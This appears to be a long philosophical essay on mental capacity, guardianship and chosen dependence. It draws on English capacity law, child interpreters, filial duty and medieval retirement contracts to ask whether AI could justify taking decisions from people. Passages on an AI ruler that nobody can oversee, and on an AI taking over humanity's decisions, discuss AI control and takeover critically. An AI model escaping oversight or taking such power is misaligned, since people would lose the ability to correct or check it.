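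Only guardianship takes the decision away from the person. Since the majority caused the shortfall and benefits from the new complexity, it should pay for trying the other three first. It would owe this even if the complexity made the minority somewhat richer too, because the minority would otherwise lose their liberty in exchange for the extra money.

Many people resent such burdens. A commenter on Overcoming Bias complains that warning labels and lessons at the pace of the slowest pupil already hold everyone else back. The complaint is fair when everything is simplified for everyone, but a standard lease doesn't prevent anybody from signing a longer one. AI also makes adaptation much easier. A system that can write a three-hundred-page lease can usually explain it in one page, although a tenant would be wise not to rely on the landlord's system for the explanation.

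It is less clear who owes adaptation when no one in particular raised the demand. If a thousand firms each made life a little harder by adopting AI, none of them has done much wrong. A government can still require firms to offer a simple route as a condition of doing business, much as building codes require ramps even from firms that have never injured anyone.

Adaptation won't always be enough, because some people will still be unable to make certain decisions even with every kind of help, as some are now. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, which discusses laws that were then recent, supports limiting guardianship to the decisions a person can't make. It questions the older legal tradition of treating mental competence as all or nothing, and argues that limited guardianship can give people more freedom without removing protection they need.

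### The Mental Capacity Act

English law already includes most of these ideas. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, presumes that a person has capacity. Anyone who claims otherwise has to show it on the balance of probabilities. They also have to show it for a particular decision at a particular time, so a man may lack the capacity to sell his house but still be able to choose his lunch.

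To make a decision for themselves, people must be able to do four things:

1. understand the information relevant to it
2. retain that information long enough to decide
3. use or weigh it
4. communicate the decision, by any means, including a blink.

Nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision until all practicable steps have been taken to help them make it. This includes explaining things in a way that suits the person, with simple language or pictures if necessary. Nobody may infer incapacity merely from an unwise choice. In 2015 a judge applied this rule to a woman who refused life-saving dialysis, partly because she dreaded growing old and losing what she called her sparkle. The judge found that she had capacity, and she died soon afterwards.

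None of these tests compares the person with anybody else. A barrister who could understand the sale of a house in a tenth of the time has no better claim to decide on it than the man who owns it. Den Hartogh gives a deeper reason for presuming capacity, which is that people can take one another seriously as moral equals only if they don't keep investigating each other's competence. Roberts holds that somebody who has shown they are competent to make a decision has a right not to be checked further or delayed, as well as a right not to have others block the decision for good. An AI assistant that always did what its user asked, but made her prove each time that she had thought it through, would violate that right.

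The Act also offers some protection against Wikler's rising threshold. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in the way it works, causes the inability to decide. People who can't keep up only because the demands have grown have no impairment, so nobody may take over their decisions under the Act. But this protection depends on how impairment is defined. If doctors came to treat today's ordinary intelligence as a disorder because revised tests scored it at 70, the rule could cover most of the present population without any change in the law.

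### A treatment that only an AI understands

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has cancer. Her oncologist offers standard chemotherapy, which keeps about 60 in 100 patients alive for five years. An AI system has designed a different course of drugs for her, which it predicts would raise the figure to 80, with a higher risk of numb fingers. The prediction depends on thousands of interactions between her genes and the drugs. The oncologist has seen the system do well with other patients, but no one, including the oncologist, can follow its reasoning.

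Under the Act, the courts require the woman to understand only the salient facts about the treatment. Patients already consent to general anaesthetics, although scientists still argue about how some of them work. It would be absurd to require her to understand the treatment as well as the AI does, because the oncologist, the judge and everyone else who might decide for her would then lack capacity too.

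The facts she needs are fairly simple. She has to understand what each treatment involves, how likely it is to keep her alive, what it may do to her hands, and what would happen if she took neither. She should also know how often the AI's predictions have come true, and that no human can check its reasoning. If she can remember all this for the length of a conversation, weigh it and say what she wants, she has capacity. She is then entitled to refuse the AI's treatment because she plays the piano and would rather risk her life than her hands, or even because she dislikes the idea of a computer choosing her drugs.

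Doctors may mistake her refusal for a sign that she can't decide for herself. Den Hartogh describes how doctors tend to accept a patient's competence when she agrees with them and start to investigate it when she doesn't. Suppose the AI is right in 99 of every 100 disagreements with patients. Each refusal is then very good evidence that the patient has made a mistake, at least if she only wants to live longer. But it is poor evidence that she can't decide for herself, because competent people would make nearly all of those mistakes too. A hospital that assessed the competence of everyone who disagreed with the AI would be applying the relative view in practice, even if the law hadn't changed.

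The case becomes harder if the AI can't put what matters into words. The drugs might subtly change her moods in a way that no comparison with ordinary experience conveys. She could then decide only whether to trust the AI, which is still a real decision but a much more limited one. She would also need some of the information to come from someone other than the AI, since whoever chooses what to tell her can largely choose what she decides.

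If she had advanced dementia and couldn't weigh the facts, someone else would have to decide in her best interests, taking account of her past and present wishes. The AI could advise on the drugs, but under current law it could not be the court-appointed deputy who makes her medical decisions, because a deputy must be a human adult. Knowing the most about drugs would not be the main qualification either. Her daughter may know nothing about pharmacology but remember what the piano meant to her mother.

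### Expertise and authority over others

Voting affects other people more than the decisions discussed so far, yet British law requires less mental ability for it than for choosing one's own treatment. Since 2006 an adult's mental state has been no legal bar to voting, and the Mental Capacity Act doesn't let anyone vote on another person's behalf.

Estlund asks whether a large enough difference in competence could justify *epistocracy*, in which those who know more have more political power. He thinks it is a weak objection that this would be paternalistic towards voters, because a right to make one's own mistakes doesn't obviously include a right to impose them on everybody else. He considers instead a right against *asymmetrical subjection*, meaning that nobody should have legal power over others unless the others have the same power over that person. Each voter in a democracy lives under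 laws that other people have largely chosen, but those people are subject to that voter's choices in the same way.

An AI that made laws would break this symmetry in two ways. It would have a power over people that they didn't have over it, unless they could still overrule it, and it would never pay the taxes or serve the sentences it imposed. Estlund nevertheless allows that the right may have limits. Hardly anyone lets small children vote, and the obvious reason is that they lack competence. He doesn't settle why that minimum level of competence is acceptable when a higher one would not be, or whether a system that made far better decisions could ever justify unequal power.

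Estlund's own defence of equal votes is that whoever imposes a political order on people must be able to justify it to every reasonable point of view. Even if educated people made better laws, someone could reasonably suspect that they were unrepresentative in some way that distorted their judgement. He thinks this suspicion is enough to deny them extra power, even if it is false. The same suspicion is at least as reasonable about an AI, which a company has built and trained for its own purposes.

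Elsewhere, Estlund calls inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". A nutritionist may know exactly what her neighbour ought to eat without having any right to lock his fridge. Estlund admits that a society that insists on equal votes may have to forgo better and more just laws. But people can take an AI's advice without making it their ruler, so they lose only the benefit of the good advice they turn down. That loss could still be terrible in a famine or a pandemic, and an equal vote doesn't make up for it to those who die.

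### Rulers whose reasoning nobody can follow

Advice is useful only if people can judge when to take it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens must be able to follow the reasons officials give and tell when officials have gone too far. Neither requirement makes much sense if no human can understand the official's reasoning.

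Central banks show how less expert people can normally hold experts to account. Their economists know more than most legislators, but they publish their minutes, answer questions in public and can lose their jobs. These checks are fairly independent, so a bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee that understands inflation. But they all depend on someone outside the bank being able to judge its work. Rost argues that if an AI were so much more capable than people that nobody could judge its work, all the checks would weaken together.

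Rost imagines an AI with a limited mandate from human governments, which they must renew regularly and can withdraw, and he assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. He then applies six tests, for legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience if it breaks down. The AI fails four of them in ways that don't depend on the details. Better design might repair two of the failures, for example by having several AI systems check one another. He thinks the other two require new political theory to explain how a ruler can justify itself to people who can't understand its reasons, and how those people can contest what it does.

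Rost considers the objection that his tests come from democratic theory, so such a ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that he hasn't rigged the tests, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. This answers only part of the objection, because a test could distinguish well between human institutions and still be unfair to anything else. But anyone who wants different tests would have to explain how people could use them to find out that an AI was governing badly, and Rost is right that this is difficult.

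He may exaggerate how much people need to understand, since they can sometimes check a result without following the reasoning behind it. A computer-written proof may be far too long for any mathematician to read, but mathematicians can still run a proof checker to confirm that every step is valid. No similar check exists for a pension reform, whose results may take thirty years to appear and depend on many other factors. Rost therefore suggests limiting an AI's mandate to matters on which people can judge it by outcomes.

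This problem also shows a weakness in the comparison with an ageing parent. If an old man can't follow how his daughter manages his savings, an accountant can check the books, and a court can remove her if she has stolen from him. The daughter is cleverer than her father is now, but not cleverer than everyone who might protect him. Humanity has no one as clever as the AI to check what it does, except another AI.

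### Cherokee Nation v. Georgia

By 1830 the Cherokee had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper printed partly in their own script. Georgia wanted their land, where prospectors had recently found gold, and had passed laws to bring it under the state's control. The Cherokee asked the US Supreme Court to block those laws. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that their lawyers had shown them to be a political society "capable of managing its own affairs and governing itself". Marshall still refused to hear the case, ruling that they were not a foreign state. He called them a "domestic dependent nation" and likened their relation to the United States to that of "a ward to his guardian", citing among other evidence that they addressed the President as their great father.

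Marshall therefore compared the Cherokee to a ward after explicitly finding them capable. The comparison expressed the difference in power between the two nations, and the guardian, the United States, claimed ultimate title to the ward's land. A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, he held that a weaker nation doesn't give up its self-government by accepting a stronger one's protection. But in 1838 federal troops drove most of the remaining Cherokee west, and thousands died. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the Court again called the tribes wards and derived federal power over them from their weakness, which it traced largely to the government's own treatment of them. This history is a good reason not to let the stronger party decide whether the weaker one needs a guardian, especially if the stronger party wants something the weaker one has. Marshall was not comparing intelligence,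 though, and one example can't prove that comparative judgements always go wrong.

### Guardianship for a species

Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, consider a similar worry about an enhanced elite that uses its great political skill to serve itself. An AI might want nothing for itself, but its owners could gain a great deal from a finding that people were no longer fit to decide. So neither the AI nor the company that sells it should make that finding.

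It is also unclear whom a guardian would be responsible for, since competence belongs to particular people facing particular decisions. Estlund doubts that a whole people is a single agent with its own right to govern itself, and humanity is even less likely to be one. If an AI took over humanity's decisions because humanity had become incompetent, it would be taking them from billions of individuals, nearly all of whom would pass the tests in the Mental Capacity Act on most matters.

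The presumption of capacity is therefore at least as strong for people whom AI has overtaken as for an elderly parent. A daughter has some reason to watch her 85-year-old father for signs of dementia, because it is common at his age, but improvements in AI give nobody a reason to watch a healthy woman of forty for signs of incapacity. Guardianship remains appropriate for people who need it now, such as those with severe brain injuries. Some of them may even stop needing it if AI can explain decisions well enough for them to decide for themselves.

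That leaves people without any impairment who can't manage some part of a world that has become too complicated, even with a simpler route and good advice. They can appoint somebody to act for them, as busy people already do. A woman who signs a power of attorney over her investments while she still understands what she is signing can cancel it a week later if she dislikes the attorney's results or manner.

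## Immigrant parents whose children interpret for them

Some parents depend on their children even though they have lost no ability. Suppose a forty-year-old bookkeeper moves from Lima to Houston with her twelve-year-old daughter. The mother is as good with figures and as shrewd about people as she was in Peru, but she speaks almost no English, so she can't read her lease or follow what the doctor tells her. Her daughter learns English at school and within two years does most of the family's talking.

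This mother meets all three conditions that may separate humanity from an ageing parent. Her abilities are intact, she probably has forty more years to live, and she became dependent because she chose to move. Her ability, H, has stayed the same while the demands of daily life, D, have risen, as they do for the man in Wikler's example who leaves the farm for the city. She therefore has a functional shortfall without an absolute decline, and only in tasks that require English.

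She chose her dependence only in a loose sense. She could foresee that she would need help, but she would probably have preferred not to need it from a child, and her daughter had no choice. Refugees choose even less than the mother did. People often accept dependence to get something else they want, and many will probably come to depend on AI for the same reason.

### At the clinic, the bank and the school

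Researchers call what the daughter does *language brokering*. *Hidden care* (2024), based on interviews with 14 people in Sydney who had done it, describes how such children help their parents with money, medical care and schooling. At a clinic, a girl may have to describe her mother's symptoms in a language she has only used with other children. At a bank, she finds out what her parents owe. At a parents' evening, she may have to translate a teacher's complaints about herself.

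An interpreter has a lot of power because neither side can easily check what she says. Some of the people interviewed in Sydney had withheld information to protect their parents. A well-meaning daughter might leave out the doctor's worst prognosis. Her mother would still make the decision, but she would base it on the facts her daughter chose to pass on and might never find out that any were missing.

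Nobody knows exactly how many children interpret for their parents. About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), but many of them have no children at home and some are children themselves. *Interpreter Child Syndrome Leading to Parentification and Anxiety in a Refugee Girl* (Yolal Karimov, 2025) cites estimates that 75 to 90% of immigrant and refugee children interpret for their families. That may be right for communities where few parents speak the local language, but it is probably too high for immigrants in general, since many arrive fluent.

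Yolal Karimov's patient was a nine-year-old Syrian girl who interpreted for her mother for 10 to 15 hours a week, including at gynaecological and mental health appointments. The girl became anxious, developed physical symptoms and fell behind at school. One case can show how bad the strain may become but not how common it is. Yolal Karimov also cites a figure of 18 to 20% for the share of child interpreters whose distress is serious enough to concern a doctor.

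### Conflict, closeness and strain

Psychologists disagree about how interpreting affects a family. Some think it *parentifies* the child, giving her an adult's role and undermining her parents' authority, and some studies have found more role reversal and more quarrels in families whose children interpreted often. Others think that in families where everyone expects to help one another, interpreting is an ordinary contribution that brings parents and children closer. Studies supporting this view found that Latino and Asian American teenagers who interpreted more had more respect for their parents and a better understanding of what their parents had given up.

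The largest attempt to settle the question is *Language Brokering and Immigrant-Origin Youth's Well-Being* (Shen, Seo and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 65 studies of 17,791 young people, with an average age of nearly 17. Participants typically rated how often they interpreted, from never to daily, and how they felt about it. They also answered questions about their families and moods.

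The table gives the pooled correlations. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 or −1 means either predicts the other perfectly. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| | Interpreting more often | Feeling good about it | Feeling bad about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict and other family problems | 0.22* | −0.02 | 0.20* |
| Closeness and other family strengths | 0.01 | 0.21* | −0.11 |
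| Distress, such as depression | 0.14* | −0.05* | 0.22* |
| Well-being, such as self-esteem | −0.01 | 0.23* | −0.17 |

Young people who interpreted more often reported more conflict with their parents but were just as close to them. The correlation with conflict is modest, at 0.22, so how often people interpret accounts for about 5% of the variation in conflict. The link with distress is weaker, and Shen and colleagues found no significant link with bad behaviour or school results.

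Shen and colleagues conclude that, on average, the evidence favours the theory of parentification. The support is only partial, because conflict is a poor measure of lost authority. Teenagers also quarrel with parents who have plenty of authority, perhaps more than with parents who have little. The meta-analysis has no separate figure for authority, so the evidence on authority is still limited to a handful of studies with inconsistent results.

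It is also unclear whether interpreting causes the conflict. In 59 of the 65 studies, researchers measured everything at the same time. Families whose children interpret most are probably also the poorest and most recently arrived, and both are reasons for tension at home. The other six studies followed people over time and gave similar results, but they are too few to settle the matter. It is similarly hard to draw conclusions from children's feelings about interpreting, because a girl who already gets on with her mother is more likely to enjoy helping her.

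Shen and colleagues also corrected for studies that may have gone unpublished, which strengthened the overall link between frequent interpreting and poor family relationships from 0.10 to 0.17. But this kind of correction is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do, so the larger figure is less trustworthy than the smaller one.

How often young people interpreted was unrelated to the quality of their family relationships in mainly Latino samples, but in mainly White samples, such as Russian and Polish immigrants, those who interpreted more often had worse relationships (a correlation of −0.26). Shen and colleagues suggest that Latino immigrants in the United States have a larger community to turn to and more translated documents, so less depends on the child, though they did not test this. If they are right, much of the harm comes from parents having nobody else to ask.

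Parents who speak the local language don't necessarily get along better with their children. *Asian Immigrant Parents' Language Use and Perceptions of Parent–Child Relationship Quality* (2026) surveyed about eighty parents and found that those who used English reported more conflict with their children than bilingual parents did. The sample was small and the difference only just statistically significant, but the result is a reason not to blame every quarrel in these families on a lack of English.

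### Professional interpreters

American health law addresses the mother's limited English by placing duties on the clinic. Under Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, nearly all hospitals, clinics and insurers must take reasonable steps to let people with limited English use their services. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires a hospital to offer a qualified interpreter, free of charge, when a patient needs one. The help must also protect the patient's "independent decision-making ability".

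The rules say quite precisely who may interpret:

- A qualified interpreter must convey what each side says without changing, omitting or adding anything.
- A child may interpret only as a stopgap in an emergency, until a qualified interpreter arrives and confirms or supplements what the child has conveyed.
- An adult relative may interpret outside an emergency only if the patient asks for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present and the relative out of the room. The relative must agree, and the arrangement must be suitable.
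- The patient may refuse language help altogether.

The private request is a sensible precaution, because a daughter who interprets her mother's request might be substituting her own. The limit on children restricts the mother's choice, since she may trust her twelve-year-old more than a stranger on a screen. But the limit is meant to protect the child and get the medical details right, and it doesn't imply that the mother's judgement is poor.

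Nobody in this arrangement treats the mother as less competent because her daughter speaks better English. She still decides whether to have the operation, and the interpreter and the translated consent form let her do so. The norm of adapted surroundings applies here to someone who has not declined. Similarly, a ramp built for a man who has lost the use of his legs also helps a woman pushing a pram, even though she has lost no ability.

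In the earlier case of the unreadable leases, the majority owed adaptation because it had made life harder. Nobody did that to this mother, who chose to move to Houston when it was already an English-speaking city. It would be reasonable to expect her to pay for her own interpreter for a tour of the art museum. But a hospital can't treat her safely, or get her valid consent, unless they can understand each other. If the hospital doesn't pay for an interpreter, the burden is likely to fall on her daughter, who had no choice about moving. So choosing to depend on others doesn't cancel a person's claim to surroundings she can manage, at least where the alternative is danger to her or an unfair burden on someone else.

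### The rules in 2026

The protection for patients remains, but it has lost part of its legal support. An executive order of March 2025 made English the official language of the United States. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) explains that the order applies only to federal agencies and leaves hospitals' duties to patients unchanged. That October, a federal court struck down parts of the current (2024) regulation. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the ruling concerned only gender identity, and the other provisions remain in force. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against discrimination by national origin, which are the legal basis for language help.

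In July 2026, HHS made a more serious change to how it enforces Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an older law that also bans discrimination by national origin wherever the government provides money. HHS dropped its interpretation that the law covers practices that unintentionally put a group at a disadvantage, and will now enforce it only against intentional discrimination. It would be much harder to use Title VI to challenge a hospital that failed to hire interpreters but didn't intend to discriminate.

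LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, points out that the change applies only to Title VI. The limit on child interpreters still stands because it comes from Section 1557. But Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital might now argue in court that the interpreter rules go further than the law allows.

Even when the law is secure, practice often falls short of it. KFF reports that about half of American adults with limited English have faced at least one language barrier in a health care setting. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a review of 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 in which language barriers played a significant part. In 32 cases the providers had not used a competent interpreter, and in 12 they had relied on relatives or friends, two of whom were children. The review covers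 only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often a relative's interpreting leads to harm.

The problem is partly financial. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, and most private insurers don't pay for interpreters, so the clinic has to, while a patient's daughter interprets for free. Relying on her may cost more overall. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a 2017 study in which easier access to interpreters reduced readmissions and saved an estimated $161,000 a month per hospital, after the interpreters' fees.

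Many countries have no explicit ban on child interpreters. *Communication across language barriers in Nordic paediatric oncology care* (2025), a survey of staff who treat children with cancer, found that under-18s still interpret in Nordic health services. The American rules don't cover banks, so the daughter in Houston may have to explain an overdraft herself even if a professional replaces her at the hospital.

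### What a grown daughter owes a healthy mother

Twenty years later, the mother is sixty. She keeps the accounts of several Spanish-speaking shops, is in good health and still struggles with official letters in English. Her daughter is thirty-two. Most people would say that the daughter owes her something, but philosophers disagree about why. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation*, only a handful of contemporary philosophers have tried to work out a theory of such duties. In each theory, a different fact triggers the duty, and a duty triggered by decline would not apply to this mother.

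#### Gratitude

On the gratitude account, the daughter owes her mother thanks for bringing her up, and perhaps for leaving Peru so that her daughter could go to better schools. She owes this because of what her mother has already done, whether or not her mother has declined. The mother's present condition affects only how the daughter should express her gratitude. A healthy woman of sixty may want a phone call on Sundays and some respect for her opinions, and at eighty-five she may want help with the stairs as well.

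The philosopher Simon Keller objects that this ties the duty too closely to sacrifice. Futility Closet's *Filial Duty* (2022) summarises his point: even people who were easy to raise seem to have duties to their parents, whereas gratitude normally depends on how much somebody gave up. Suppose the daughter has a brother who was born in Houston after the family became comfortable. Their mother gave up far less to raise him, but hardly anyone would say he may call her half as often.

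This is a fair objection to measuring gratitude by sacrifice. A defender of the gratitude account could reply that people are also grateful for love and for what they received, and the brother had as much of both. The account is harder to defend for parents who gave their children little of either, but many people would accept that children owe such parents less.

#### Special goods

Keller's own account, in *Four Theories of Filial Duty* (2006), starts from what only a son or daughter can give. Anyone with a car can drive the mother to the shops, and any competent interpreter can translate her tax bill, but only her children can let her see how their lives turn out or give her the sense that the family she started is carrying on. Keller calls these *special goods*, and thinks grown children have a duty to provide them because they are uniquely placed to do so, within a relationship in which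 their parents have given them special goods too.

A parent doesn't have to be in decline to be owed this duty. Keller (2009), in *Filial duty*, gives two examples of what people may owe their parents: keeping in touch with them, and taking them in when they are sick or elderly. The bookkeeper is already owed contact. On this account, a professional can also take over the interpreting without relieving the daughter of anything important. If she hires an excellent interpreter and then stops visiting, she neglects the part of her duty that nobody else can do for her.

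It is harder to explain why being the only possible source of something obliges a person to provide it. A novelist may be the only one who can finish her series, but her readers have no right to the last volume. Keller can answer that the daughter, unlike the novelist, has received similar goods from the people who now want them from her. But then her duty seems to rest largely on what her parents did for her, as it does in the gratitude account.

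Welch (2012), in *A Theory of Filial Obligations*, rejects both accounts as they stand and combines them. On this view, grown children often have extensive obligations to meet their parents' needs, because doing so expresses gratitude for the goods their parents once provided. Needs matter more here than in Keller's account, so a parent's decline would usually increase what the child owes. But a need is enough to create an obligation even without a decline, and the mother still needs somebody to read her the letter from the tax office.

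#### Vulnerability

Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) bases special duties on vulnerability. We have a particular responsibility for people whose interests depend heavily on what we do, because they would be harmed if we failed them, whatever the reason for their dependence. At forty, the mother could have all her abilities and still be highly vulnerable to her daughter, because a mistake about the dose of a medicine might have put her in hospital.

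The daughter's duty to interpret shrinks when other help is available, such as a clinic's interpreter, because her mother then depends on her less. Goodin also thinks that people should reduce vulnerability that leaves somebody open to exploitation, not just treat that person well while it lasts. A daughter who follows his advice would help her mother find evening classes and a bilingual accountant, even though her mother would then need her less.

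This account's main weakness is that it has little to do with being a son or daughter. If the mother relied on a bilingual neighbour for everything, the neighbour would seem to owe her as much as her own child does. The account also seems to place a heavy duty on a girl of twelve because she was the one who spoke English. Goodin can reply that the girl was herself far more vulnerable to the adults around her, and that they should have found another interpreter. He has no such easy reply about the neighbour. But a duty that doesn't depend on family ties is easier to apply outside families, for instance to a company whose customers can't manage without its software.

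#### Reverence and remonstrance

The *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers, treat reverence as a greater part of what a child owes her parents than support. This is the point of passage 2.7, the remark about dogs and horses that Berggruen cites. A child owes reverence simply because they are her parents, so a mother who earns her own living has the same claim to it as one who can't leave her bed.

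A child who interprets for a parent can give support without reverence. A daughter may translate every word correctly and still sigh at her mother's questions, or answer the doctor before her mother has spoken. Her mother gets all the help she needs but is made to feel like a burden. Neither the hospital's rules nor Goodin's account deals very well with this, because the harm is small and no medical error follows.

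In passage 4.18, Confucius says that when parents are wrong, their child should tell them so gently and respectfully. If they won't listen, the child should remain reverent and not resent the trouble. Translators disagree about whether one phrase means that the child shouldn't disobey or shouldn't stop trying to persuade them, but the child doesn't take over on either reading. So if the mother is about to sign a bad lease, her daughter should translate it accurately, tell her it is a bad lease, and accept that she may sign it anyway. The presumption of capacity requires something similar, although Confucius's reason is the parents' standing rather than their competence.

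Deference is a more serious problem when it would harm other people. The mother might ask her daughter to tell a clinic that she has no infectious disease when she has one. If the daughter protests gently and then complies, she wrongs the other patients. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that one should follow what is right rather than one's father. This rule would have the daughter refuse to lie, but it gives parents less authority than some readings of the *Analects* do. But even Xunzi does not give a child the right to overrule a parent who is only being foolish about her own affairs.

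According to Manyul's *New Issue of Dao, and Article Discussion*, the philosopher Cecilia Wee argues that Western theories such as Keller's don't capture Confucian ideas of filial duty very well. The case of the mother in Houston suggests one reason. Theories based on gratitude, special goods or vulnerability each explain the duty by something else, such as a past kindness or a present need, so the daughter can ask whether she still owes anything. On the Confucian view, she should hardly need to ask. That makes the duty more secure, but harder to justify to somebody who doubts it and harder to extend to anyone who isn't literally the parent's child.

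On all four accounts, a child can owe a parent something even if the parent hasn't declined. Decline mostly changes what the child owes, by adding to what the parent needs. The accounts differ in how secure they leave a healthy parent. Gratitude can fade and vulnerability can pass to somebody else, which is one reason some parents have preferred a written agreement about their upkeep.

### What the mother has that humanity may lack

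The bookkeeper from Lima resembles humanity more closely than a frail parent does, but she is better off in at least three ways. First, she can learn English. Learning it at forty is slow, but English doesn't get harder while she studies, and after a few years she may not need an interpreter for most things. For people trying to keep up with AI, the demands of daily life may keep rising while they study.

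She can also turn to other people. A cousin who speaks both languages can listen to the daughter for five minutes and notice that she left something out. Checking an interpreter takes no more skill than interpreting, and millions of people have that skill. People who can't follow an AI's reasoning may have only another AI to check it, and two systems from the same company might well make the same mistakes. The comparison between Latino and Russian or Polish families is some evidence that dependence on a single helper is harder on everyone, including the helper.

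Finally, Congress and HHS, which had no stake in this family's arguments, wrote the laws that protect the mother. Her daughter can't amend Section 1557 when she is tired of waiting for the interpreter. AI companies, by contrast, can lobby over the rules that bind them, and officials may use the companies' own systems to draft those rules. The mother's protection isn't fully secure either. According to LeadingAge, HHS issued its July rule without first inviting public comment, and the rule took effect immediately. But the mother can complain to a congressman, and she can vote once she is naturalised.

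The American rules already require a qualified human translator to review a clinic's machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, or if accuracy is essential. This gives the patient a check that depends on neither the machine nor her daughter. This check will work only as long as enough people train as translators, and fewer will want to if machines do most of the paid work.

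## Parents who retire by agreement, and Moravec's plan to retire humanity

The bookkeeper in Houston accepted dependence because she wanted to live in another country. Peasant parents in much of Europe chose it more directly. For centuries, many handed the farm to a son or daughter, often while still able to work it, in return for food, fuel and a room for life. If people ever leave the world's work to machines and live on the proceeds, they will be making a similar bargain. In 1994 Hans Moravec described how they might do it.

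An agreement to depend on others can still be a bad one. It matters whether the people who made it knew what they were agreeing to, whether they had real alternatives, who enforces the promise made to them, and whether it can be revoked. Peasants had good reason to think about all four, because a parent who agreed to bad terms could end up begging.

### Handing over the farm

The best evidence for the English agreements comes from the records of manor courts, which landlords held for their tenants. Clark (1982), in *Some Aspects of Social Security in Medieval England*, describes how old villagers looked for somebody to manage their land and transferred it by contract, on condition that the new holder kept supporting them. The contract could secure the help a family would have given anyway or replace that help, so even peasants without children could find a successor.

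These agreements were very popular in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries because the population was large and there was little new land to farm, as the reference article *Widows and the Elderly* explains. An heir usually couldn't start a household until he had land, so parents were under pressure to give theirs up. The custom lasted long after that. Lundh and Olsson found that nineteenth-century farmers on estates in Scania, in southern Sweden, handed over their farms to a child, or sometimes a non-relative, in return for lifelong board and lodging. Men retired at about sixty and women a little earlier. In Germany, the deed that gave a young tenant his farm could list his duties to the retired couple as well as his rent, according to German History in Documents and Images.

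Many of these men could probably have kept working past sixty, although that was not young for a ploughman. Smith (2025) reports in *How did the elderly poor survive in the past?* that English men who depended on poor relief received their first regular payments in their early to mid-seventies on average. Most presumably worked for as long as they could before that. The comparison is rough because the countries and centuries differ. Some parents had little choice, since a lord or a village might impose an agreement on ageing tenants once they could no longer work the land.

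Gaunt (2011), in *The property and kin relationships of retired farmers*, a chapter on northern and central Europe, begins by noting that pensions and institutions for the old had become very expensive. Some social workers hoped that sons and daughters would take their parents back into their homes, which might be cheaper and perhaps more humane. The farm agreements suggest some caution about this, because peasant parents often lived beside their children, yet many still wanted a court to record what the children owed.

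### A widow's terms in King's Lynn

Some agreements specified how many pairs of shoes a parent would get each year, or which door and fireplace they could use. *Retirement*, a page of the On-line Reference Book for Medieval Studies, translates a complete agreement from King's Lynn, a port in Norfolk, dated 7 January 1359. It concerns a town widow, Alice de Glosbrigge, and a dealer in skins, Thomas Reynald, who may or may not have been a relative. But its terms resemble those of the farm agreements and show clearly how they worked.

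Alice had a right to 104 shillings a year for life, or two shillings a week, from a property that Thomas owned with another man. She agreed not to collect this rent as long as Thomas gave her:

- enough food and drink, of the same quality as he provided for himself and his wife
- a room suited to her status, which she and her visitors could enter and leave freely
- as much heating and as many candles as she needed
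- a bed with four linen sheets, and new clothes every Easter, including a fur-lined coat and three pairs of shoes
- help from one of his maids, day or night
- £2 13s. 4d., roughly half a year's rent, whenever she asked for it.

Most of this was in goods and services rather than money, so Alice would not go hungry if bread became more expensive. The clause about food also tied her meals to Thomas's, so he could not spend less on her food without eating worse himself, and she would eat better if he grew rich. A fixed allowance would not have protected her from rising prices or from falling behind the rest of the household.

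The mayor and another town officer kept in the town's common chest the document that gave Alice her rent. If Thomas defaulted on any of the terms, the document would come back into force and he would owe her the 104 shillings again. If he kept his word until she died, his side would get the document. ORB suggests that he hoped to support her for less than the rent and keep the difference. He could make this profit while keeping the agreement, but would lose it if he defaulted.

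In the countryside, the land usually served as security. If the younger person failed to provide what the agreement required, the farm went back to the parent. The lord, the manor court and the neighbours all helped to enforce this, partly because the lord wanted a tenant who could pay rent and the village did not want another beggar.

### Broken promises

Not everyone had Alice's security. In 1292 John Feyrewyn complained to the king's judges that he had paid Richard le Carpenter, a clerk in Shrewsbury, £4 to keep him. According to his complaint in ORB, as soon as Richard had the money, he restricted John's movements and fed him scraps of bread, so that he nearly starved. John asked for his £4 back. This is only his side of the story, but his position was plainly weaker than Alice's because he had handed over cash, which Richard could have spent.

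Children broke such promises too. According to History News Network's *Medieval Pension Crisis*, a peasant widow of High Easter, in Essex, fought her daughter in court over her own upkeep in the mid-fourteenth century, and other old people in the county copied her arrangement. In Leuven, in the Low Countries, a widow called Yde gave her property to a man who then left her in need. She had often begged her neighbours for help, and they testified for her. The court cancelled the agreement and took the property from him.

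Yde recovered her property because the other side had broken its promise, but old people who had simply changed their minds could not always get out of such an agreement. Jan, who also lived in Leuven, had agreed to live with his nephew, a butcher, and then found that he couldn't bear the smell of the slaughterhouse. The nephew persuaded the court that he looked after his uncle very well, and Jan had to stay.

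Some parents therefore included terms for leaving in their agreements. Mette, of Harderwijk, gave her property to her daughter in return for food, clothing and lodging. If the two did not get along, the daughter would pay her eight guilders a year to live elsewhere. That was about thirty days' wages for a skilled worker, so it probably would not have been enough to live on. Others kept their property while they lived and promised the carer a legacy, which they could cancel by changing their will.

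A parent who took back a farm at seventy-five might no longer have the strength to work it, but she could offer it to a niece or a landless stranger on better terms. She could stop depending on this particular child, however much her own abilities had declined, because other people wanted the farm.

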